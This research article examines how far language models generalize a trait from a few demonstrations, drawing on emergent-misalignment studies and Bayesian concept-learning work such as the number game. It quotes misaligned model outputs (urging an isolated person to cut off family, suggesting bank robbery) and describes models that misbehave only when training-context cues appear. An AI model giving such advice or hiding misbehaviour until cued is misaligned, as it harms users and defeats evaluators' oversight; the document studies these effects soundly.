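# Predicting how broadly a language model generalizes a trait from a few demonstrations

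## What is being predicted and how it is scored

A language model can pick up a behaviour from a handful of examples and sometimes applies it to topics the examples never mentioned. How far the behaviour spreads varies with the model and the set of examples. The task is to predict, before running the model, how far it will spread.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, prompted Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight questions about money, each followed by a reckless answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which uses similar material, describes the kind of advice: invest the emergency fund in volatile assets, borrow to speculate, put the savings into one high-risk opportunity. After the eight examples, Liu and Wang's team asked the model a question on another subject. They used 64 such questions and ran them with ten different sets of examples.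 Of the answers, 30.6% were misaligned, meaning badly at odds with human values by a rubric explained below. When the examples gave extreme-sports advice instead of financial advice, the figure was 32.3%. In one sample answer, from a further set of questions, the model advises a person who feels isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

Each question with its reckless answer is a demonstration, an example of behaviour from which the model may generalize. The eight demonstrations fit at least two hypotheses. One is a narrow rule, "give reckless advice about money", which would limit the behaviour to that topic. The other is a broad disposition, "be reckless", in which case the topic was incidental and the model should also give reckless answers about loneliness. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses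 the word persona for a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic".

Gemini's recklessness lasted only as long as the prompt did. This is in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's behavior but not its weights (its internal numerical parameters). Fine-tuning is further training, often on thousands of examples, that changes the weights, and its effects persist into later conversations.

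Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that a model shows after exposure to one narrow kind of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice, suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to get money.

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in models fine-tuned on insecure computer code, and most of the field's measurement methods are based on their tests. Most of the literature therefore studies harmful traits, although the prediction problem applies to other traits too.

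### Weighing the hypotheses

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a learner should weigh competing hypotheses. Take the weight a hypothesis had before any demonstration (its prior). Multiply by the probability of the demonstrations if that hypothesis is true (the likelihood). Then divide by the total over all the hypotheses, so that the new weights sum to one:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

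Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the weight of $h$ after the demonstrations.

To apply the rule to the finance case with invented numbers, suppose the priors are 98% for "give careful advice", 1.5% for the narrow rule and 0.5% for the broad disposition. Suppose also that a careful adviser gives a reckless answer 1% of the time. Eight reckless answers in a row then have a probability of 1 in 10^16 under the careful hypothesis, so its posterior is close to zero. The other two hypotheses both make eight reckless finance answers close to certain, so their ratio stays at three to one, and the posterior is 75% for the narrow rule and 25% for the broad disposition. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance of a reckless answer to the question about loneliness is 25%.

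That figure depends on the three-to-one ratio, which the demonstrations did not change, and on the assumption that both hypotheses make the demonstrations equally probable. The assumption is open to doubt because, if the trait were general, it would be a little odd for all eight examples to concern money.

Whether language models do anything like this is an empirical question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives two kinds of explanation for why the effects of narrow training spread to unrelated behaviour. On the inference account, the training data are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and the model updates an estimate of its author that it uses on every topic. On the accumulation account, the spread is a by-product of optimization, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.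 A Bayesian forecast could be accurate on either account, since it only has to match the observed rates, but the inference account alone gives a reason to expect that it will.

### Breadth as a number

A forecast needs to predict a quantity to be testable, because almost any result would fit a forecast such as "the recklessness will spread somewhat." Calculating that quantity takes three measurements.

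The in-domain rate is the share of answers that show the trait on the demonstrated topic. The out-of-domain rate is the same share on topics absent from the demonstrations. The baseline is the rate without the demonstrations, and each of the other two rates needs its own. Breadth is the rise on other topics as a fraction of the rise on the demonstrated one:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{p_{\text{out}} - b_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}} - b_{\text{in}}}$$

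Breadth is near 0 for a model that has learned only a narrow rule and near 1 for one that has fully acquired the disposition. If the demonstrations did not change the in-domain rate, breadth is undefined because there is nothing to generalize. Mukherjee and colleagues plot the two rates on separate axes instead of dividing them, and find a roughly linear relationship after a rescaling called the probit transform.

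The baseline for a prompted model is the same model with an empty context, which gave no misaligned answers out of 256 in one of Liu and colleagues' experiments. The baseline for a fine-tuned model is harder to choose, because training on almost anything may change a model's behaviour a little. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1 8B on statements of unpopular aesthetic taste, and separately on toilet humour, and found that 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers were misaligned. A 6% rate after training on reckless finance could therefore have nothing to do with the recklessness. The better control is a model trained on the same questions with good answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained such a control for twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, and the controls behaved almost the same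 as the original model. So the effect of harmless training seems to depend on how odd the data are, and a same-questions control will not always reveal it.

Baselines also differ between traits. In the tests that Domingues and colleagues ran, models were already deceptive in 46 to 70% of cases before any fine-tuning, so deception had less room to rise than behaviours that began near zero. Their remedy is to divide each rise by the room available:

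$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% then counts as 0.5, and a rise from 0% to 20% counts as 0.2. Breadth should be a ratio of these adjusted rises when the in-domain and out-of-domain baselines are far apart. When both baselines are close to zero, the adjustment makes little difference.

A single out-of-domain figure still combines tax questions with questions about loneliness. It is better to order the test topics by their distance from the demonstrations and compute breadth at each distance. For the finance demonstrations, insurance and mortgages would be near, career choices somewhere in the middle, and philosophy far. The hypotheses then predict different patterns. If the model learned a narrow rule, breadth should drop sharply at the edge of the topic. If it learned a broad disposition, breadth should stay roughly level,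 and if it generalizes by similarity, breadth should decline gradually with distance.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ranked 822 prompts from real chatbot users by their distance from the fine-tuning data, measured in the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less "evil" the farther the prompt was from that data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated because it comes from whichever layer of the network correlated best, but the pattern holds across many layers. Distance was also confounded with open-endedness in three of the four datasets, where the prompts nearest to the training data were also the most open-ended and so left more room for a bad answer. The fourth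 dataset, insecure code, had no such overlap, and its answers still became less "evil" with distance.

Test questions can differ from the demonstrations in wording and format as well as topic, so a forecast of breadth has to specify all three. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that look well behaved on the standard questions after a corrective treatment but become broadly misaligned again when the questions contain cues from the training context.

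### From free answers to a rate

The usual procedure starts with open-ended questions, which the model answers in its own words. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, experimenters sample several per question: ten in the case of Domingues and colleagues, 50 or 100 in that of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

A second language model, the judge, then rates each answer. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) prints a typical judge prompt. In it, the experimenter first expresses worry that the other model "might be harmful for humans", then asks the judge for a number from 0 ("totally misaligned") to 100 ("totally aligned"). The judge may instead reply CODE if the answer is unrelated Python code, or REFUSAL if the model plainly declined. Gupta and colleagues reasonably object that the opening line is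 leading.

A separate rating measures coherence. Domingues and colleagues use a scale on which 0 is nonsense, 50 is a partly meaningful but rambling answer, and 100 is a clear answer. An answer counts as misaligned when its alignment rating is below 30 and its coherence rating is at least 50. The misalignment rate is the share of all answers that count as misaligned.

That recipe does not measure the in-domain rate, because most of the stock questions are outside the training topic. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds a separate 0 to 100 rating for how dangerous the in-domain advice is. This is useful, but dividing an alignment score by a danger score would give a poor ratio. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this problem by having one judge sort the answers in every domain into the same categories: showing the persona, not showing it, or degenerate text.

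Liu and colleagues checked the judge against human labels in two audits. In the first, two people labeled 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from. They agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the judge's kappa with their settled labels was 0.87. The judge flagged 85% of the answers that the humans called misaligned and rarely flagged one that they had not. The second audit used 80 answers from the study's other conditions and deliberately over-represented hard cases. One human rater confirmed all 14 answers that the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed.

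Li and colleagues report looser agreement between human and judge scores, with a correlation of about 0.60 on 200 answers. They take this as a sign that the judge is reliable. The agreement is probably good enough for averages over hundreds of prompts, but a judge score is weak evidence about any single answer.

The cut-off at 30 can make the misalignment rate unreliable. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate mostly measured how often it gave one particular score. When scores bunch like this, choosing "below 30" or "30 or below" can change the rate a lot. Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers under different judges and boundary rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* reports a wider spread for one set of 400 answers from a finance-trained model: 9.85% with GPT-4o as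 judge, 5.75% with the open model GPT-OSS, and 0.50% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. This is one author's test of one model, but the comparison is clean because only the judge changed. Domingues and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging over all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability, and by using two judges from different model families.

Breadth is a ratio, so judge errors affect it a little less than they affect a raw rate. If baselines are near zero and the judge misses the same share of misaligned answers everywhere, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the error cancels. But that share may vary. In the second audit by Liu and colleagues, all the misses fell in the conditions where the model was under pressure to misbehave.

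### Where the rates mislead

Some test questions are close to the training topic. The 64-question suite includes requests for quick money and questions about physical risk and medical safety, and a reckless answer to a quick-money question is weak evidence of broad generalization when the demonstrations were about finance. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every question involving money, physical danger, health, illegality or a person in acute distress. They chose which questions to remove from the question text alone, before looking at any results. On the remaining 35 questions, the rate for the finance demonstrations was 28.6%, only slightly below the original 30.6%, so in this case the trait did spread beyond the training topic.

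Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, point out that a finance-trained model may answer "What is your wish?" with risky investment talk. They consider this leakage, because the question permits an answer on any subject and the model returns to its training topic. They would count only a general shift in character, such as hostility to humans. When they told the judge what the training data had been and asked it to discount leakage, measured misalignment fell. One of the original experimenters replied below the post that leakage matters less for showing that the effect exists than for claiming that one model has more of it than another. Forecasts of breadth make this kind of comparison.

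Paraphrases inflate the apparent amount of evidence. If five of the questions are versions of "what do you think about humans?", a model that answers one badly will tend to answer all five badly, so they should not be counted as five independent failures. Liu and colleagues sorted their 35 strict questions into 16 families of related meaning and weighted each family equally. The rise over their control condition (the same advice shown as quoted documents) barely changed, from 27.4 to 27.9 points. Its 95% interval widened a little, to 13 to 45 points, so forecasts of 20 and 40 points would both have passed.

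The measured rate of misalignment depends on how incoherent answers are counted. In one side experiment by Liu and colleagues, a model gave 256 answers. A coherence filter removed 102 of them, and 7 of the remaining 154 were misaligned. That is 4.5% of the remaining answers, or 2.7% of all 256. Without the filter, 33 answers were unsafe, or 12.9%. For their main results, Liu and colleagues divide by the full count, which keeps a condition from looking worse only because more of its answers were incoherent. Mukherjee and colleagues discard the whole evaluation when a quarter or more of the answers are degenerate.

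Papers also differ in how they score refusals. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) drops them from the count, whereas *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* scores them as fully aligned. If a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and gives 10 misaligned answers, the first rule yields a misalignment rate of 20% and the second 10%.

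Incompetence can also be scored as misalignment. In Hao and Andrews's study, a small model fine-tuned on customer-support dialogues told a user that a metal rod in one hole of an electrical outlet was safe. The judge marked the answer as misaligned, though a lack of knowledge is the more likely explanation. Domingues and colleagues test general ability separately and flag any model that loses more than five percentage points while its misalignment rises. The model with the largest rise in their study, Ministral-3-14B, had lost 6.7 points, so part of its misalignment score may reflect lost ability.

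The choice of questions causes the largest distortion. For the original insecure-code model, Nadaf cites a misalignment rate of 20% on 8 selected questions and 6% on 48 pre-registered ones (questions fixed in advance). If the model's in-domain rate were 80% and its baselines zero, its breadth would be 0.25 on the first set and 0.075 on the second, so a forecast that was correct for one set would be off by a factor of about three for the other. Nadaf states every rate together with its question set and never compares rates across sets.

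Small question sets also make real effects hard to detect. Misalignment varies from question to question. In the finance condition of Liu and colleagues, it rose on only 21 of the 35 strict questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models misbehave on the same questions where the raw pre-trained model scored badly. The average correlation was about 0.3 with either 24 or 320 questions, but the result was statistically significant for none of the 16 fine-tuned models tested on 24 questions and for six of the seven tested on 320.

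A low score on a short list of questions can hide a change completely. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, eight models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight selected questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the adjusted scale in the longer test. They also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of those pairs, at least one of eight measured behaviours differed by more than 0.20.

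### Equal rates, different breadth

The out-of-domain rate alone is not enough to decide whether a forecast was right. Suppose two hypothetical models have seen the same reckless finance demonstrations, have a baseline of 2% on every topic, and each give reckless answers to 20% of the out-of-domain questions. These questions are split equally among near, middle and far topics.

| | Finance (in-domain) | Near | Middle | Far | Out-of-domain average | Breadth |
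|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 50% | 8% | 2% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Model B | 26% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.75 |

Model A's breadth is (20 − 2) / (92 − 2), or 0.20. Model B's is (20 − 2) / (26 − 2), or 0.75. Model A learned the trait thoroughly but shows it mostly on money and neighbouring topics. Its breadth on far topics is zero, so a test set of only philosophy questions would have detected no generalization. Model B barely learned the trait, but what it learned shows up on almost every topic. A forecast of "narrow rule" would be about right for A and badly wrong for B, but the two models can't be distinguished by the 20% figure they share.

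The ratio also becomes imprecise when the in-domain effect is small, as it is for Model B. If Model B's 26% came from 100 independent answers, the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. Its breadth could then be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.17, even if the out-of-domain rate were known exactly. A thousand in-domain answers would narrow the range to 0.67–0.85.

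## Listing the rules and dispositions the demonstrations fit

Someone had to write down the three hypotheses about the reckless finance answers before Bayes' rule could weigh them. A hypothesis missing from the list in effect has a prior of zero, so no number of demonstrations can raise its probability. If the list had also included "be reckless wherever something could be lost", the same eight demonstrations would have given a different forecast for the question about loneliness.

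Psychologists face the same problem when they model how people learn a concept from a few examples. Their best-known test case is a guessing game with numbers.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a short computer program that accepts whole numbers up to 100 if they fit a simple concept and rejects the rest. The participants saw one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

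After seeing only the example 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they thought 8 more likely than 9 or 6, and 17 more likely than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two close to one and everything else close to zero. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings fell with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three numbers beyond them.

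Tenenbaum's model treats each hypothesis as the set of numbers that the program would accept. Of its 5,083 hypotheses, 33 are mathematical rules: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers with the same last digit. The other 5,050 are intervals, one for every run of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. The model splits half of the prior equally among the rules and spreads the other half over the intervals, favouring medium-sized ones. A single rule therefore starts with about 1.5% of the prior and an average interval with about 0.01%.

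To predict whether the program accepts a new number $y$ after the examples $D$, the model adds up the posterior weights of all the hypotheses that contain $y$:

$$P(\text{yes to } y \mid D) = \sum_{h} v_h(y)\,P(h \mid D)$$

Here $v_h(y)$ is 1 if $h$ contains the new number $y$ and 0 otherwise. This step, called hypothesis averaging, averages $v_h(y)$ over all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior.

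Seven of the 33 rules contain 16: even numbers, squares, multiples of 4, multiples of 8, powers of 2, powers of 4, and numbers ending in 6. Four of those seven also contain 8, two contain 6 and one contains 9, so weighting them equally agrees with the participants' preference for 8. No rule on the list contains both 16 and 17, so the preference for 17 over 87 must come from the intervals. There are 1,360 intervals that contain 16, of which 1,344 also contain 17 and only 224 contain 87.

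The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit 76 candidates: even numbers, powers of 2, and the 74 intervals that start at 1 or 2 and end at 64 or higher. All 76 contain 32, so the model gives 32 a probability of 1 regardless of how the candidates are weighted. All except powers of 2 contain 24. Because "even numbers" and "powers of 2" have equal priors, the prior weights alone would give 24 a probability of at least one half, but people rated it close to zero. The model matches their ratings only because of the size principle, which gives smaller sets more weight relative to larger ones with each example that fits.

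The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 all fit within each of 1,248 overlapping intervals, but no rule on the list contains all four. Averaging over these intervals produces the gradual decline that the participants showed.

The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle. A version that used only the smallest hypothesis that fit, instead of averaging, accounted for 47%, mainly because it generalized far too narrowly after one example. The sample was only eight people, and Tenenbaum left two parameters of the prior free, but neither easily explains gaps this large.

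Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, collected a much larger dataset of 272,700 yes-or-no answers from 606 people. They used 255 example sets of one to four numbers and asked about every number from 1 to 100. When Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, fitted Tenenbaum's model to these answers, the model fit best with 0.9 of the prior on the rules, instead of one half. The choice of example sets may explain part of the difference. Bigelow and Piantadosi drew their sets from 79 concepts built from mathematical functions, so participants probably saw few sets that only an interval would fit.

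### Lists that nobody writes by hand

Most subjects lack arithmetic's stock of ready-made rules, so one option is to derive the list from what people find similar. In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum ran a clustering algorithm on published ratings of how alike ten mammals are. The algorithm grouped the most similar animals, then merged the groups until all ten belonged to one tree. Each of the tree's 19 clusters, from single species to all ten, became a hypothesis about which animals might share an unfamiliar disease.

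With only the tree's clusters, the model had to generalize the same way from cows and squirrels as from chimps and squirrels, because every cluster containing either pair contains all three animals. But a disease found in cows and squirrels seems more likely to affect horses than one found in chimps and squirrels. Sanjana and Tenenbaum fixed this by adding unions of two or three clusters, with a lower prior for each extra cluster. The resulting model matched people's judgments slightly better than the best similarity-based model. Unions matter for traits too, because a language model that has seen reckless answers about money and skydiving could learn to be reckless on only those two topics.

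A second substitute is to build rules out of parts. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008), the researcher supplies some basic features, and a grammar combines them with "and" and "or" into every rule they can express. Longer rules have lower priors. In one classic experiment, people sorted objects that had four two-valued features. The rule "the first feature is 0" has a prior of about 1 in 600, while "the first and third are 0, or the second and fourth are 0" has a prior of about 1 in 17 million. The short rule misclassifies two of the nine training examples and the long one misclassifies none, so which rule is more probable depends on how readily the model treats an example as an outlier. With that readiness as its only free parameter, the model reached an R² of 0.98 with people's answers. An older rule-learning model did equally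 well on this experiment but used several more parameters.

A grammar like this gives the broad disposition a higher prior than the narrow one, because "be reckless" uses one feature and "be reckless when the question is about money" uses two. This reverses the three-to-one ratio in the finance calculation. But if "financially reckless" is itself a basic feature, the broad disposition loses its advantage. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that all their results depend on the choice of basic features.

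*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses a language model instead of a hand-made grammar to read the examples and propose concepts in plain English. In the number game, the same model then translates each proposal into code that determines which numbers fit the concept, and the method weights the proposals using Bayes' rule. With a prior tuned on human judgments, 50 to 100 proposals were enough for a very close fit to Tenenbaum's data. Proposals made without seeing the examples fit poorly, because there are too many possible concepts for the model to find the right ones by chance.

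Ellis also tested the method on 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, where it reached an R² of 0.81. A competing model, which used a grammar of 28 basic elements chosen for that dataset, did slightly worse even after about a billion search steps. Ellis then invented a concept, "shapes with the majority colour". Sixteen new participants learned it quickly, as Ellis's model had predicted, but the grammar could not express it.

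Proposals in plain language suit dispositions, since people have words for "sycophantic" or "reckless" but no formal grammar for generating such traits. Ellis admits that these proposals also add degrees of freedom, such as which language model to use and how to prompt it. The priors that fit best came from human judgments, and GPT-4's answers were quite unlike people's when Ellis asked it the number questions directly, so a list that works for people is only a starting point for a language model.

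### What the hand-built list leaves out

Tenenbaum's list does worse on the larger dataset. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) used a neural network to find out why. They trained the network to imitate Tenenbaum's model on 100,000 artificial games, until the two were almost indistinguishable, and then trained it further on people's answers to 178 of Bigelow and Piantadosi's example sets. On 51 unseen sets, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the original model. A network trained without the imitation stage reached only 0.54, so the hand-built list was still a useful starting point.

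Weighting the same hypotheses better would not have closed the gap. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for every hypothesis, the correlation rose only to 0.67. When they also let each hypothesis assign its own probability to every number, instead of equal probability to the numbers in a fixed set, it rose to 0.78. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the content of the hypotheses.

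Two of the unseen sets show how people's judgments differed from Tenenbaum's model. Given 66 and 78, the model assigns a posterior of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" and only 0.05 to "even numbers". People mostly missed the multiples of 6 or found them less compelling, and the network's predictions corresponded to a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers". Given 8, 80 and 48, Tenenbaum's model assigns a posterior of 0.89 to "multiples of 8", but people also accepted even numbers, numbers ending in 8, and all the numbers in the eighties.

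The network did not predict the eighties. A likely explanation is the rule "contains the digit 8", which fits all three examples and covers both the eighties and the numbers ending in 8. This rule is not among Tenenbaum's 33, so Lake and colleagues could not have found it with their method of interpreting the network, which describes the network's predictions as a mixture of hypotheses from the original list. They acknowledge this limitation.

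People's candidates included cruder and more superficial patterns than a mathematician would write down, which suggests that a forecaster should list such patterns too. For a language model, these might be the length of the demonstrated answers or a phrase they all happen to share.

### Writing a list for a trait

A trait has no ready-made list either, but a forecaster can produce one systematically by asking what the demonstrations have in common in five respects:

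- **Topic:** what the questions are about.
- **Manner:** how the answers are worded.
- **Intent:** what the answers are trying to achieve.
- **Speaker:** what type of person would write them.
- **Situation:** the circumstances in which the answers would make sense.

For each respect, the forecaster writes a narrow candidate that barely extends past the demonstrations, a broad one that covers nearly everything, and one in between. Candidates based on topic alone would miss differences in motive. Eight reckless answers about money might come from a person who loves risk or from one who wants the user to lose money, and these two people would answer a question about loneliness differently.

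Suppose, for example, that each demonstration asks for the name of a bird and each answer gives a name from the nineteenth century. For the northern cardinal the answer is "cardinal grosbeak", as in John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*. The candidates might be these:

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Old names for birds | Old names for animals and plants | Old names for everything |
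| Manner | Swap in an old name, otherwise write normally | Use old-fashioned vocabulary | Write in nineteenth-century prose |
| Intent | Follow one old bird guide | Prefer historical sources | Give outdated information |
| Speaker | A collector of old bird books | A nineteenth-century naturalist | Anyone living in the nineteenth century |
| Situation | The user is cataloguing old bird prints | The user is working on a historical project | The conversation takes place in the nineteenth century |

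The next step is to remove candidates that the model could not apply. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, which extended the number game to 500 well-known cities. They wrote 18 hypotheses by hand, such as "African cities" and "cities with NFL teams". They dropped "cities that hosted the Summer Olympics" because most language models could not reliably tell which cities those were. By the same reasoning, "follow one old bird guide" should be dropped if the model does not know what the guide contains.

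Each remaining candidate then needs a definite prediction for every test question, which makes it a set like those in the number game. Here are five of the candidates and their predictions for four test questions. "Old" means an answer that fits the nineteenth century, such as "consumption" for tuberculosis or the telegraph as the fastest way to send news abroad. The weights are invented.

| Candidate | Weight | Name a flower | Name a disease | Fastest way to send news | Write to a friend |
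|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old names for birds | 40% | modern | modern | modern | modern |
| Old names for animals and plants | 20% | old | modern | modern | modern |
| Old names for everything | 15% | old | old | modern | modern |
| Outdated information | 5% | old | old | old | modern |
| A nineteenth-century speaker | 20% | old | old | old | old |
| **Forecast: share of old answers** | | **60%** | **40%** | **25%** | **20%** |

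The bottom row comes from hypothesis averaging, which adds up the weights of the candidates that predict an old answer to each question. If the model always gives old names for birds and the baselines are zero, breadth is the average of the four forecasts, or about 0.36.

The last two candidates predict different behavior only on the letter to a friend. Without that question, the forecaster would have to merge them or find another that separates them.

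The forecast also declines gradually from flowers to letters, although every candidate is all-or-nothing. Uncertainty among several nested rules makes breadth decline gradually with distance, so a gradual decline doesn't show that a model generalizes by similarity. Tenenbaum drew this conclusion about people and argued that rules and similarity are two ends of one continuum. The forecaster would have to look for sudden drops at the edges of particular candidates to tell the two apart in a language model.

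### Why logic does not choose the candidates

The table leaves out countless candidates that fit the demonstrations equally well. One is "use old names for birds, and for flowers on Tuesdays". Tenenbaum's example from the number game is "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which fits the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, though nobody in the experiment seems to have considered it.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this into a general puzzle, the new riddle of induction. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

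Which words look simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with, just as the prior of a composed rule depends on the basic features in the grammar. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would need a date to define "green" (grue before it, bleen after). The date is therefore a poor reason to dismiss "grue". Goodman called the predicates that people are willing to extend to new cases projectable. He thought their record of past use made them projectable, not their logical form.

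A forecaster therefore has to judge which candidates are projectable for the model, and human intuition can mislead. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when cues from the training context appear, even though a rule like "give reckless advice, but only when the question looks like the training data" sounds as contrived as "grue". This is a good reason to keep situation among the five respects.

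Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, measured projectability directly. They took a version of the small model Mistral 7B with no safety training and fine-tuned it on answers written to fit one of four ethical outlooks: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties), virtue-based, or subordinate to human authority. Some versions were trained on examples from many areas of safety, and others only on harassment or only on illegal acts. Even the narrow training made the models safer in all areas. But the outlooks that did best after broad training were not always the ones that did best after narrow training, so some carried over to new topics better than others. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that an outlook projects well if the model already had a robust representation of it from pre-training. Such a representation would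 be the model's equivalent of the record of past use in Goodman's account.

### Fixing the list in advance

The freedom to choose candidates also raises the main objection to the approach. Suppose the model with the old bird names starts praising steam engines but keeps modern names for flowers. A forecaster could then add "an enthusiast for nineteenth-century technology" to the list, give it a high prior, and claim to have explained the result. With enough freedom over the list and the priors, a Bayesian account can fit any result, so it doesn't predict any particular one. Sanjana and Tenenbaum made a similar complaint about an earlier Bayesian model of reasoning about animals. The earlier model placed no limits on the learner's hypotheses and had no general method for setting priors, so it gave no numerical predictions that they could compare with their own.

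To avoid adding rules to fit the result, researchers can fix the list beforehand, using evidence other than the behaviour they want to predict. Tenenbaum based the two kinds of hypothesis on earlier studies of which digits from 0 to 9 people find similar. Those studies had found groups with a shared mathematical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and runs of neighbours, such as 1 to 4. Tenenbaum still tuned the prior's two free parameters, but could not add a rule to explain each odd response. Goodman and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing test cases that suited their theory, so in their own experiment they picked the training examples at random from 128 possible objects.

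For a trait, the forecaster should write down the candidates, their weights and the test questions before running the model. If a language model proposes the candidates, the forecaster should also record its name and the exact prompt. Otherwise, a forecaster could try several prompts and keep the list that makes the forecast look best.

Results can refute a list fixed in this way even if the weights are left open. In the bird example, every candidate that predicts an old answer about sending news also predicts old names for diseases and flowers. So the share of old answers can't rise from one column to the next, whatever the weights. If the model recommended the telegraph more often than it used old flower names, by more than chance could explain, the list would be wrong under any weights. If the shares fell in the predicted order but at the wrong levels, the list could still be right, but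 the weights would be wrong.

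## Estimating which hypotheses the model already favours

In the finance example, eight reckless answers left the odds between the narrow rule and the broad disposition where they started, at three to one. Dividing Bayes' rule for the broad disposition $b$ by Bayes' rule for the narrow rule $n$ shows why:

$$\frac{P(b \mid D)}{P(n \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid b)}{P(D \mid n)} \times \frac{P(b)}{P(n)}$$

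If both hypotheses make the demonstrations equally probable, the first factor on the right is 1, however many demonstrations there are. If no other hypotheses are left and the baselines are near zero, the forecast breadth is the broad disposition's share of the prior odds, which is 0.25 in the finance example and would be 0.75 if the odds were reversed. A forecaster who can't tell which of these priors is closer to the truth can't say much about how broadly the model will generalize.

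### The bird-name experiment

The old bird names in the earlier example come from an experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples, each pairing a request for a bird species with a name that people used in the nineteenth century but not today. They trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

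Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to birds, the model behaved as if it were the nineteenth century. When the experimenters asked how many states the US has, it answered 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

Other harmless datasets had similar effects. A model trained on the German names of cities that now belong to Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues replicated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

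Their explanation of the bird-name result compares three hypotheses about the assistant. The first is the modern persona that GPT-4.1 already had. The second is a nineteenth-century persona, by which they mean any mixture of characters and behaviours that presupposes the period. The third is a birds-only persona, which is nineteenth-century when the question is about birds and modern otherwise.

A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic bird names, so the training data have a far higher likelihood under the nineteenth-century persona.

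But the birds-only persona, by definition, makes the training data just as probable. It should also have been easy to learn, because every prompt was a request to name a bird species and the model had only that one trigger to memorize. The likelihood therefore explains why the model didn't adopt the modern persona, but not why it adopted the general nineteenth-century persona rather than the birds-only one.

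Betley and colleagues suggest that the birds-only persona is more complex in a way that fine-tuning penalizes. Their reason is that GPT-4.1 learned from many texts with nineteenth-century speakers, but plausibly from none in which a speaker belongs to that century only when naming birds. The model should therefore devote more of its capacity to the general persona, and a short LoRA run on 208 examples probably can't take it far from what it already represents. A penalty on complexity acts as a prior, so it would favour the general persona.

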